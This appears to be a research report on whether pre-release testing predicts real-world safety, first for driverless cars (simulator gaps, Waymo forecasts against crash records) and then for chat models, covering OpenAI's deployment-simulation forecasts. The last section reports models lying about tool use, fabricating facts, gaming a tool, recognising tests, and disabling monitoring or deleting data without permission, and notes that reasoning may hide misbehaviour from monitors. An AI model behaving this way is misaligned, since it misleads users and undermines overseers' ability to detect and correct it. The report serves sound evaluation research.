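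These samples are small. Even if we treat the runs as independent, five unsafe runs out of eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 24% to 91%. If unsafe runs were as common among all the tests that passed in simulation as they were in these 15 runs, running each of the roughly 1,268 passing tests once on the track would produce about 85 unsafe runs, compared with about 16 from the 26 or so failing tests. The figure of 85 is probably too high, because three of the five passing tests were deliberately chosen to be close to unsafe ones. But only five runs used tests far from the unsafe ones, and although all five were safe, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

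Repeating only the simulated failures on a track can reveal false alarms, but not hazards that the simulation missed. Fremont and colleagues found such a hazard because they also ran track tests of scenarios that had passed in simulation.

### Small cars and their digital twins

Physical tests are much cheaper with small cars. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16 scale car on an 11 m indoor track and a digital twin, a virtual copy of the car and track. Three neural networks, one at a time, steered the car along the lane using camera images.

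In normal driving, the distributions of the networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the simulation and the physical car. The physical car still took a less smooth path and kept a different position in the lane. A developer who compared only the steering commands would have concluded that the simulation matched reality.

The researchers then altered the camera images during driving, using 19 effects such as fog, blur and changed contrast, each at five strengths. They scored each lap by whether the car left the track, how early it left and whether it recovered. The simulated and physical laps scored the same in 58% of 285 pairs, while the physical lap scored worse in 27% and the simulated lap in 15%. Image changes calculated to push the car off course worked better in simulation, where the score was worse in 16 of 36 pairs and never better. The direction of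 the error therefore depends on the kind of test, so a developer can't correct for it by making every simulated test stricter by a fixed amount.

The physical car failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated car had passed. To find such failures without repeating every test, the researchers ran the driving network many times on each image from the simulated laps, randomly switching off parts of the network, and measured how much its steering varied. Repeating only the 42 tests with above-median variation would have caught 21 of the 25 failures, compared with about 12 for 42 tests chosen at random. In all four failures that this method missed, the car left the track and could not get back.

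Stocco and colleagues trained a separate copy of each network for each setting, so some of the differences may come from the training rather than the simulator. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) avoided this problem by using the same driving software in every setting. It tested two systems on a small car that had to avoid obstacles. One is a single network that turns camera images into steering commands. The other has separate parts for detecting obstacles with a depth sensor, planning a path and following it.

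They also tried two intermediate setups. In one, a real car drives around a room, but the software receives simulated sensor data that match the car's position. In the other, called mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with virtual objects added. All four setups gave the same verdicts in the easier tests. These are the failures in the others:

| Test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Fully real |
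|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Separate parts, same obstacles | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Single network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulation gave false alarms in the first test and missed hazards in the other two. To find out why it missed hazards in the second test, the researchers bypassed obstacle detection and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, so its earlier failures came from obstacle detection.

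The simulated car's motion was inaccurate too. Given the same commands to turn left, it drove in a circle with a radius 45% smaller than the real car's. But when the planner had the obstacles' positions, both cars passed every run, probably because the software continually corrects the car's course. Unlike the errors in perception, this large error in motion did not change the result of this test.

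Mixed-reality tests gave the same verdicts as the real ones, but they require a real car, enough space and a tracking system, and they run no faster than real time, so they can't replace thousands of simulated runs. The cars were small and slow, so it is unclear how far any of these results apply to full-size cars at road speeds. The cars also met no traffic, so the experiments did not test how realistically simulated drivers react.

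### When simulations disagree with one another

Even repeated runs of the same simulation can differ. Fremont and colleagues took four of their track runs, entered the pedestrian's actual timing into the simulator, and repeated each simulation five times, and the car's path varied from run to run. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

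The researchers measured the largest deviation between two paths on a scale where one unit is a position error of 1 m or a timing error of 1 s. Repeated simulations differed from one another by about 1 to 4 units on average, and from the track run by 5 to 11. A developer can average out the variation between simulations by running more of them, but not the difference from the track run.

Different simulators can also give different verdicts on the same scenario. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simple simulators with detailed ones. The simple ones give the driving software the exact positions of obstacles and use a simplified model of the car's motion. The detailed ones model the physics more fully, and for one of the two driving programs tested they also simulate its sensors, but each test takes roughly two to four times as long. When 592 scenarios were run in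 both kinds of simulator, the verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one program and 62.3% for the other.

Most of this agreement is on scenarios that passed. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. The text of the paper says that the cheap simulators mostly erred by missing failures, but the error rates in a footnote imply that false alarms were more common. The footnote's rates reproduce the overall agreement figures, although it seems to have swapped the names of the two programs. For the program with 78.5% agreement, they imply the following:

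| | Detailed simulator: pass | Detailed simulator: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator: pass | 77% | 5% |
| Cheap simulator: fail | 17% | 2% |

By these figures, marking every scenario "pass" without simulating anything would have matched the detailed simulator's results 93% of the time. The overall rate of agreement is therefore a poor measure of whether a less detailed simulator can find failures. The less detailed simulator found only about a quarter of the failures that the detailed one reported.

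SimFusion uses the paired results to train a program that predicts whether the two simulators will agree on a new scenario. If the program predicts agreement with high confidence, the scenario runs in the less detailed simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. In the same amount of time, this method found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, all confirmed in the detailed simulator. It also needed 31% fewer detailed runs. Much of the gain came from having two simulators, since choosing between them at random found over 80% as many failures as SimFusion did.

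SimFusion still misses hazards. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the less detailed simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% in a motorway scenario. This makes SimFusion more useful for finding failures than for showing that few remain. The experiment also assumes the detailed simulator is correct and includes no physical tests. If both simulators omit glare from wet roads, a test may pass in both and still fail on a physical vehicle.

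### What 235 studies measured

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on the gap between simulation and reality. A search of 4,195 publications from 2018 onward found 235 studies that measure the gap or try to reduce it. Of these, 179 (76%) try to reduce it, for example by making simulated images more realistic or putting real equipment into the simulation. Some kind of measurement or validation is reported in 94% of the 235 studies.

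The measurements fall into four main families: sensor data, driving behavior, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, nine from at least three, and three from all four. To show that a flaw in simulated images matters, a researcher has to trace its effect from the images to the car's behavior and then to the verdict. Measurements from a single family can't show this, and measurements from several aren't enough on their own, because a study can measure image quality and collisions separately without testing whether one affects the other.

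The mapping does not count the studies that compare simulated verdicts with physical ones. The closest figures it gives are for the 34 studies that report safety outcomes, eight of which report pass or fail results or how often a human had to take over. Neither figure sets an upper or lower limit on the number of comparison studies, because some studies may report collisions in simulation only. The eight include the small-car study by Stocco and colleagues. The track study by Fremont and colleagues is listed under collisions instead.

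Lambertenghi and colleagues also say they can't tell from their data how many studies trace a discrepancy to a changed verdict. They call for shared collections of paired simulated and physical runs that report both kinds of disagreement and separate routine scenarios from those near the boundary between passing and failing. A developer deciding which simulator flaws to fix first has a large literature on reducing flaws, but much less evidence on which ones change test results.

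### Comparing failure rates

A developer might accept some wrong verdicts if simulation gave the right overall failure rate. In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues propose a measure of this called Risk Estimation Fidelity. The developer estimates the probability of failure per scenario from real tests (θ_r) and again from simulated ones (θ_s). The simulator qualifies if

P(|θ_s − θ_r| < ε) > 1 − α

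where ε is the largest acceptable difference and 1 − α is the required confidence.

Their example uses invented numbers and counts near-misses as failures. In 500 real scenarios there are 17 near-misses, a rate of 3.4%. In 2,000 simulated ones there are 45, or 2.25%. The developer wants 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. The observed difference is 1.15 points, and its standard error is

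√(0.034 × 0.966 / 500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0088

or 0.88 points. With a normal distribution, this gives a probability of about 83% that the difference is within the limit, so the simulator does not qualify.

The developer then doubles the simulated scenarios to 4,000 and finds 102 near-misses, which raises the probability to 91%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the simulated rate happening to rise from 2.25% to 2.55%. If the rate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the simulated scenarios would have raised the probability to only 84%, and running unlimited simulations would have raised it to 85%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 real scenarios, and more simulation can't reduce that part.

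The developer then improves the simulator, which now produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios, or 2.9%, and just qualifies. A further 50,000 simulated scenarios give a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval is for the simulator's near-miss rate and does not include the 3.4% observed in real scenarios. The interval for the real rate is much wider, from 1.8% to 5.0%.

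The method breaks down for rare failures. Suppose a car crashes in one real scenario out of 100,000. A sample of 500 will almost certainly contain no crashes, and a simulator that can never produce a crash will match it perfectly. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, implying certainty, even though 500 scenarios without a crash are compatible with any crash rate up to about 0.6%, which is 600 times the true one. By the rule of 3 / F, ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 from real tests alone would take about 300,000 scenarios without a crash. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that developers also need evidence about how well the simulator's physical models work and how carefully its makers built it. They leave the method for combining such evidence with test results to future work.

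A simulated car and a real car can also fail at similar rates but in different tests. In the 2025 experiments by Lambertenghi and colleagues, simulation and reality disagreed in three tests. Across those tests, the simulated car failed 5 of 16 runs and the real car failed 7 of 16, but all of the simulated car's failures were in the one test that the real car always passed.

The measure also treats equally large overestimates and underestimates of risk the same. Zhao and colleagues suggest changing this, because developers may tolerate false alarms, while a missed hazard could be catastrophic. One way would be to limit only how far the simulated rate may fall below the real one. In the first version of their example, the simulated rate is already below the real one, so this change would not have helped the simulator qualify.

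The last step in their procedure is to repeat the comparison after release, once the cars have driven far enough for rarer failures to appear in the fleet's records.

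## Did testing before release predict how driverless fleets performed on the road?

Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough to check some of its early test results. Its cars had driven roughly a million miles without a human driver by the end of 2022, and 271.3 million by June 2026. Waymo published three studies before most of that driving, so they can serve as forecasts, although only one implies a crash rate.

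### What Waymo predicted

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) is the earliest study and the one that implies a rate. It counted every contact between a Waymo car and anything else in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix. Nearly all of those miles were driven in 2019 with a trained driver ready to take over. Because these drivers prevented some crashes, Waymo simulated what would have happened without them.

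1. The simulation starts when the driver takes over. It uses the car's recorded position and speed, and runs the software version that the car was using that day.
2. If the simulated car overlaps with the recorded path of another road user, a model of how people avoid collisions replaces the recording.
3. If the two still touch, the event counts as a simulated contact. Its severity depends on the speed and angle of impact.

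More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact, and the rest led to 29 simulated contacts. There were also 18 real contacts. Eight of these 47 contacts, five simulated and three real, were severe enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle.

The second forecast came from *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, published in 2021 by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. They reconstructed the 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 that suited their method. They then replaced the human drivers one at a time with Waymo's system, which gave 91 simulations. In 52, Waymo's system replaced the driver whose unexpected maneuver had started the crash, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond, and it avoided 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining three (8%), another car hit it from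 behind, as in the original crash.

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because avoiding the original driver's mistake is an easier test than responding to someone else's. For example, if the original driver ran a red light, a system that stops at red lights will avoid that crash.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests Waymo ran before it began driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. In more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, another road user did something surprising, such as stepping out from behind a parked truck. The researchers compared Waymo's system with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger. No human driver is always that attentive. The model also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome, which a real driver can't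 do.

The researchers sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. Waymo's system met the requirement to do at least as well as the model in every group, on both collisions and impacts likely to cause serious injury.

Kusano and colleagues did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur, and they say the tests do not predict how many crashes will occur. The result is closer to a forecast that Waymo's cars would do at least as well as an attentive driver in each of these types of conflict.

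Waymo also checked how well the scenarios covered events in test driving by reviewing 419 simulated collisions in which a safety driver had taken over and Waymo's car had been responding to someone else. The scenario set had no equivalent for 106 of them, or 25%. Of those 106, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in ways the testers hadn't included. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, but reviewing another 419 collisions might have revealed more gaps.

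### What happened on the road

Waymo's safety page compares its driverless cars' crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places. For driving through June 2026, the company reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The last figure is based on about three crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

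These are the main types of injury crash:

| Crash type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
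| Following an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

An earlier peer-reviewed analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered the first 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than with human drivers (95% interval: 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types it compared was significantly more common with Waymo.

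Waymo's total distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles for fatal crashes, but that figure assumes no deaths and unchanged software, whereas Waymo's total combines many software versions. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, did its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used the crash reports that driverless car companies must send to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Many of these reports describe trivial contacts that a human driver would never report, so the researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of 736 incidents from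 2021 to 2024.

Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

### Disputed points about the human benchmark

All of these percentages depend on the estimate of how often humans crash, which differs between the two groups. For injury crashes in all cities together, they find nearly the same reduction, 81% and 82%, but Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 3.77. For San Francisco, their estimates of the human rate are 1.27 and 6.71.

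Part of the gap comes from unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo raises its human benchmark to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the overall benchmark falls to about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. Teoh and colleagues left out Waymo crashes that a human driver probably wouldn't have reported, instead of adjusting the benchmark.

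Location probably explains much of the remaining gap in San Francisco. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's method matches the cars' routes more closely, but neither group could adjust for time of day because nobody publishes human mileage in enough detail.

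Waymo's cars are also often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Nobody was inside in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. This can't explain the whole drop in injuries, since airbag deployments fell by as much.

People also disagree about which human drivers a driverless car should have to beat. The benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes them suitable for estimating whether replacing today's drivers would reduce crashes. Waymo used a stricter standard in its own collision avoidance tests, a driver who is sober and attentive. Nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers or use the road record to check whether Waymo's cars met the standard they passed in simulation.

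### Comparing the forecasts with the record

The 2019 driving data and the later record both include counts of crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. The crash types don't match exactly but are close enough for a rough comparison.

| Crash type | 2019 driving, real and simulated | Per million miles | Driverless record through June 2026 | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing or turning paths | 5 | 0.82 | 12 | 0.04 |
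| One vehicle hits another from behind | 2 | 0.33 | 34 | 0.13 |
| Head-on | 1 | 0.16 | 9 | 0.03 |
| Single vehicle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All types | 8 | 1.3 | About 79 | 0.29 |

The forecast was far too pessimistic. A rate of 1.3 is about the same as the human benchmark that Waymo now uses for Phoenix, so anyone who took the simulation at face value in 2020 would have expected the cars to do about as well as human drivers. In Phoenix, they later had 77% fewer of these crashes than the benchmark. Because the 2019 rate was based on only eight events, it could have been anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.6, but even the lower end is twice the later rate.

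Waymo's software may have improved. Schwall and colleagues deliberately simulated each event with the software of the time, and later versions benefited from what the company learned from these events. The simulation may also have exaggerated the danger. Four of the five crashes on crossing or turning paths were simulated, and the forecast was furthest off for this type of crash. The one head-on crash was also simulated, and the researchers assumed that a driver on the wrong side of the road would not react at all. The cars also drive in different places now. We can't separate these explanations without a forecast and a road record for the same software.

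The Chandler study seems to have predicted road performance better, though its result could be close to the road record by coincidence. Waymo's system avoided the crash in about 84 of the 91 roles, or 92%, and the road record has 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. But reconstructed human crashes can't reveal the system's own mistakes. The study also covered deaths in one suburb, while most of the road record comes from other places and includes serious injuries.

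The forecasts were right about one pattern, that Waymo's cars would have the most trouble with drivers behind them. Another car hit Waymo's from behind in all three unchanged Chandler cases and in 15 of the 16 rear-end contacts in the 2019 driving. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The 40% figure is uncertain, since its 95% interval barely includes no difference. However, this pattern was easy to predict without a simulator, because a car has much more control over the gap in front of it than over the gap behind.

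The collision avoidance tests also covered this kind of crash only partly. Their collision count excludes impacts to the rear of Waymo's car. Their separate count of serious injuries includes those impacts, but Kusano and colleagues did not try to estimate the risk that a car behind would hit Waymo's after it braked to avoid something else. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

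No published study appears to compare a simulated forecast for one version of a fleet's software with that version's crashes on the road. The closest is *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025), which fits a statistical model of driving behavior to recordings from Waymo cars. Simulated cars that follow this model crash about as often as real ones, while a model based on the normal distribution produces too few crashes. This supports the statistical model but doesn't test Waymo's software or its scenarios.

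A good record on the road after scenario testing doesn't show that scenario coverage predicted it. Waymo also used other methods, including hazard analysis and simulated driving over recorded routes, and it started in small areas and expanded gradually. Any of these could have contributed to the record. Waymo also releases only versions that meet its criteria, so no failed versions are on the road to compare with the ones that passed.

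Waymo could still test its forecasts by publishing, before each release, the number of crashes of each type it expects. At the current rate, a version that drives 20 million miles would have about 13 injury crashes, enough to reveal a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two or more. Serious injuries are too rare to test this way. They occur about once per 100 million miles, so most versions would have none.

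Automatic emergency braking could provide a better test, because carmakers sell many systems, and good and bad ones are on the road at the same time. Researchers could check whether the models that brake best on a test track also have the fewest rear-end crashes or insurance claims. According to Waymo's safety page, the technology prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. This is evidence for the technology in general, but it would support the track tests only if the benefit were larger for cars that did better on them.

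### Failures that testing did not prevent

A fleet with few crashes can still fail in ways that its crash rate doesn't measure, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco outage. Three other failures involve different premises of the scenario coverage argument.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées aux autobus scolaires* (2026). Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect that could cause cars to pass a bus after slowing or stopping for it.

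The premise most clearly in doubt here is that the pass criteria catch harmful outcomes. A car that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nobody, so the violation won't show up in crash statistics or in a test that counts collisions and injuries. Waymo may have tested its cars' behavior around school buses separately, but a test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have missed this defect.

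The repair may not have been adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA reported that most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished updating its cars. The update may still have had an effect, because NHTSA opened its first investigation only in October 2025, so most of the period it examined came after the update, and the fleet was driving more and more miles. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, though schools were closed for part of that time. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. The earlier calculations of residual risk assumed that a developer who finds a fault repairs it completely, and these incidents are a reason to doubt that assumption.

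Flooded streets stranded several Waymo cars in San Francisco in November 2026. In 2019 and 2020, Waymo kept its driverless cars off the road in heavy rain, but a limit based on weather doesn't exclude streets that stay flooded after the rain stops. If the developer's description of the operating domain leaves out standing water, a scenario set can cover the whole description without including a flooded street. If the description does include standing water, then either the scenarios were inadequate or the cars failed to recognize the water in a way that the tests had missed.

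The third failure involved Cruise, a driverless car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car then dragged the pedestrian, probably causing further injuries. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road that month, and Teoh and colleagues list the crash as one of two that were each enough to shut down a company's program.

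To reveal this failure, the scenario set would have needed a case in which someone else's crash throws a person in front of the car. The test would also have had to continue after the first contact, because the dragging came afterward. A test that ends at impact gives the same result for a car that stays where it is and a car that drives on with a person underneath.

Cruise also failed to report the crash fully to NHTSA, which led to a consent order in 2024. Every comparison between forecasts and performance on the road depends on companies reporting their own crashes. Cruise did not publish its mileage either, so Teoh and colleagues could count its crashes but not calculate a crash rate. The evidence on whether testing predicts performance therefore comes almost entirely from one company, which has a good record and chose to publish it.

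## Does simulating a deployment predict how an AI system behaves after release?

OpenAI forecast how often one version of a chat model would misbehave, then measured how often that version did. No published study appears to have made the same comparison for a driverless fleet. Few developers publish such checks, although the International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of an "evaluation gap" between how AI systems perform in tests before release and how they behave in use.

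### Replaying real conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for simulating a deployment. Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to replace it with GPT-5.4.

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
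2. GPT-5.4 writes the next reply.
3. Software searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. The researchers fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehavior, and another language model grades every reply. The share of replies with a given misbehavior is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader examines real conversations with GPT-5.4, and the researchers compare the two rates.

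For example, a user might have asked GPT-5.2 for train times and then for the total price of three tickets. GPT-5.4 receives both questions and GPT-5.2's answer to the first, and answers only the second.

Because the sample is random, each kind of request appears about as often as it did in recent use, so the developer doesn't need a separate estimate of the operational profile or a catalog of scenarios. Coverage then depends on the sample's size and on whether the search and the grader catch the misbehavior in it.

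Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content and lying about using tools, in about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers and conversations with attached files, among others, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in March 2026, before the release, and revised them in April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes.

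### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their deployment simulation method with one of OpenAI's standard tests, a set of difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The comparison covered 27 cases, nine kinds of disallowed content at each of three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

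Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model scored 0% unsafe, so the prompts did not predict a direction of change. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

Before a release, a developer sees only the forecasts and can't know which rates will change. For GPT-5.4, eight of the 20 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. In five of those eight, the real rate then moved in the direction of the forecast. The 92% figure comes from comparing the simulated rates of the old and new models, which is a better comparison because an error that affects both simulations equally cancels out.

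These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. The error was unusually large for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browsing tool while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21, and the real rate tripled when it was forecast to fall.

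Across 60 combinations of misbehavior and model, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because common misbehaviors tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

The researchers had registered a stricter test in advance. If a forecast gives a misbehavior the probability p, and it occurs in K of N real replies, the forecast's loss is

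loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower loss means the forecast made the actual outcome less surprising. The researchers compared simulation's average loss with that of two alternatives: assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change, and using estimates from the difficult prompts. The table gives the probability of a result at least this favorable to simulation if simulation had no advantage.

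| Version of the analysis | Against "no change" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors in the two alternatives | 0.66 | 0.047 |

So simulation probably beats the difficult prompts, but none of the three versions shows that it beats assuming no change. Simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 misbehaviors, but its two large errors, on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, outweighed its success on lying about tools. It did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with the lower loss for 8 of 11 misbehaviors, compared with 3 of 9 for the rest. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, although assuming no change is bound to predict them badly.

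### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. Any difference between this result and GPT-5.4's real rate comes from the environment, while the difference from the original forecast comes from the change in openings.

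The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from that which runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed this.

Changed usage mattered less, but this result applies to successive versions of one chat product, released months apart. The researchers warn against extending it to a model with very different abilities. The rates of many misbehaviors also varied from week to week while one model was in use, often by more than they changed between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Sampling only the newest conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

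The search for new kinds of misbehavior has been tested on only one real case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues report that their search would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. A misbehavior that occurs about 3 times in 100,000 replies would appear 20 times on average in a sample that size, and there is at most a 0.5% chance that it would appear fewer than ten times. The researchers could therefore rule out new misbehaviors above that rate, provided that the search notices anything that occurs at least ten times.

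### Do models recognize the tests?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records and asked it to classify each as a test or as real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.38% of real conversations. According to OpenAI, it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests. Many traditional tests were easy to recognize from their format, such as a prompt that asked for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests were mostly about schoolwork or came from users trying out the model.

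A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one while working, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. They found it in 62% to 76% of runs in two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On this and the other measures of test recognition, the rates in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

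Metagaming doesn't always lead to better behavior. OpenAI found that it became more common during the training of an earlier model, o3, and accompanied both good and bad actions. A developer therefore can't correct a test result by a fixed amount for each case of metagaming.

### Simulating the tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and many of them read or change files. An unreleased model with access to live systems during the test might cause the harm that the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools, working from about 120,000 recorded coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the record of the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

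A language model acting as a judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of a task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to guessing. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge, so another judge might do better. More direct evidence comes from rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own recorded tasks, which produced rates of misbehavior similar to the real ones.

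The record of the original run becomes less useful once the new model's tool calls differ from the old model's. Log replay in driving tests has the same limitation.

A newer model was harder to test this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 54,218 simulated coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as disabling monitoring or deleting stored data without permission, 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one only 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Those records came from several models, so part of the difference between them and Astra's runs may come from Astra itself rather than from flaws in the simulation.

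Astra's advantage remained after OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned being tested. This filter would miss cases where a model recognized the test without mentioning it. The same system card also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehavior. The monitor relied on that reasoning to identify misbehavior, so the count of 34 may be too low.

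### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With 100,000 WildChat openings for each of three newer models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave more often.

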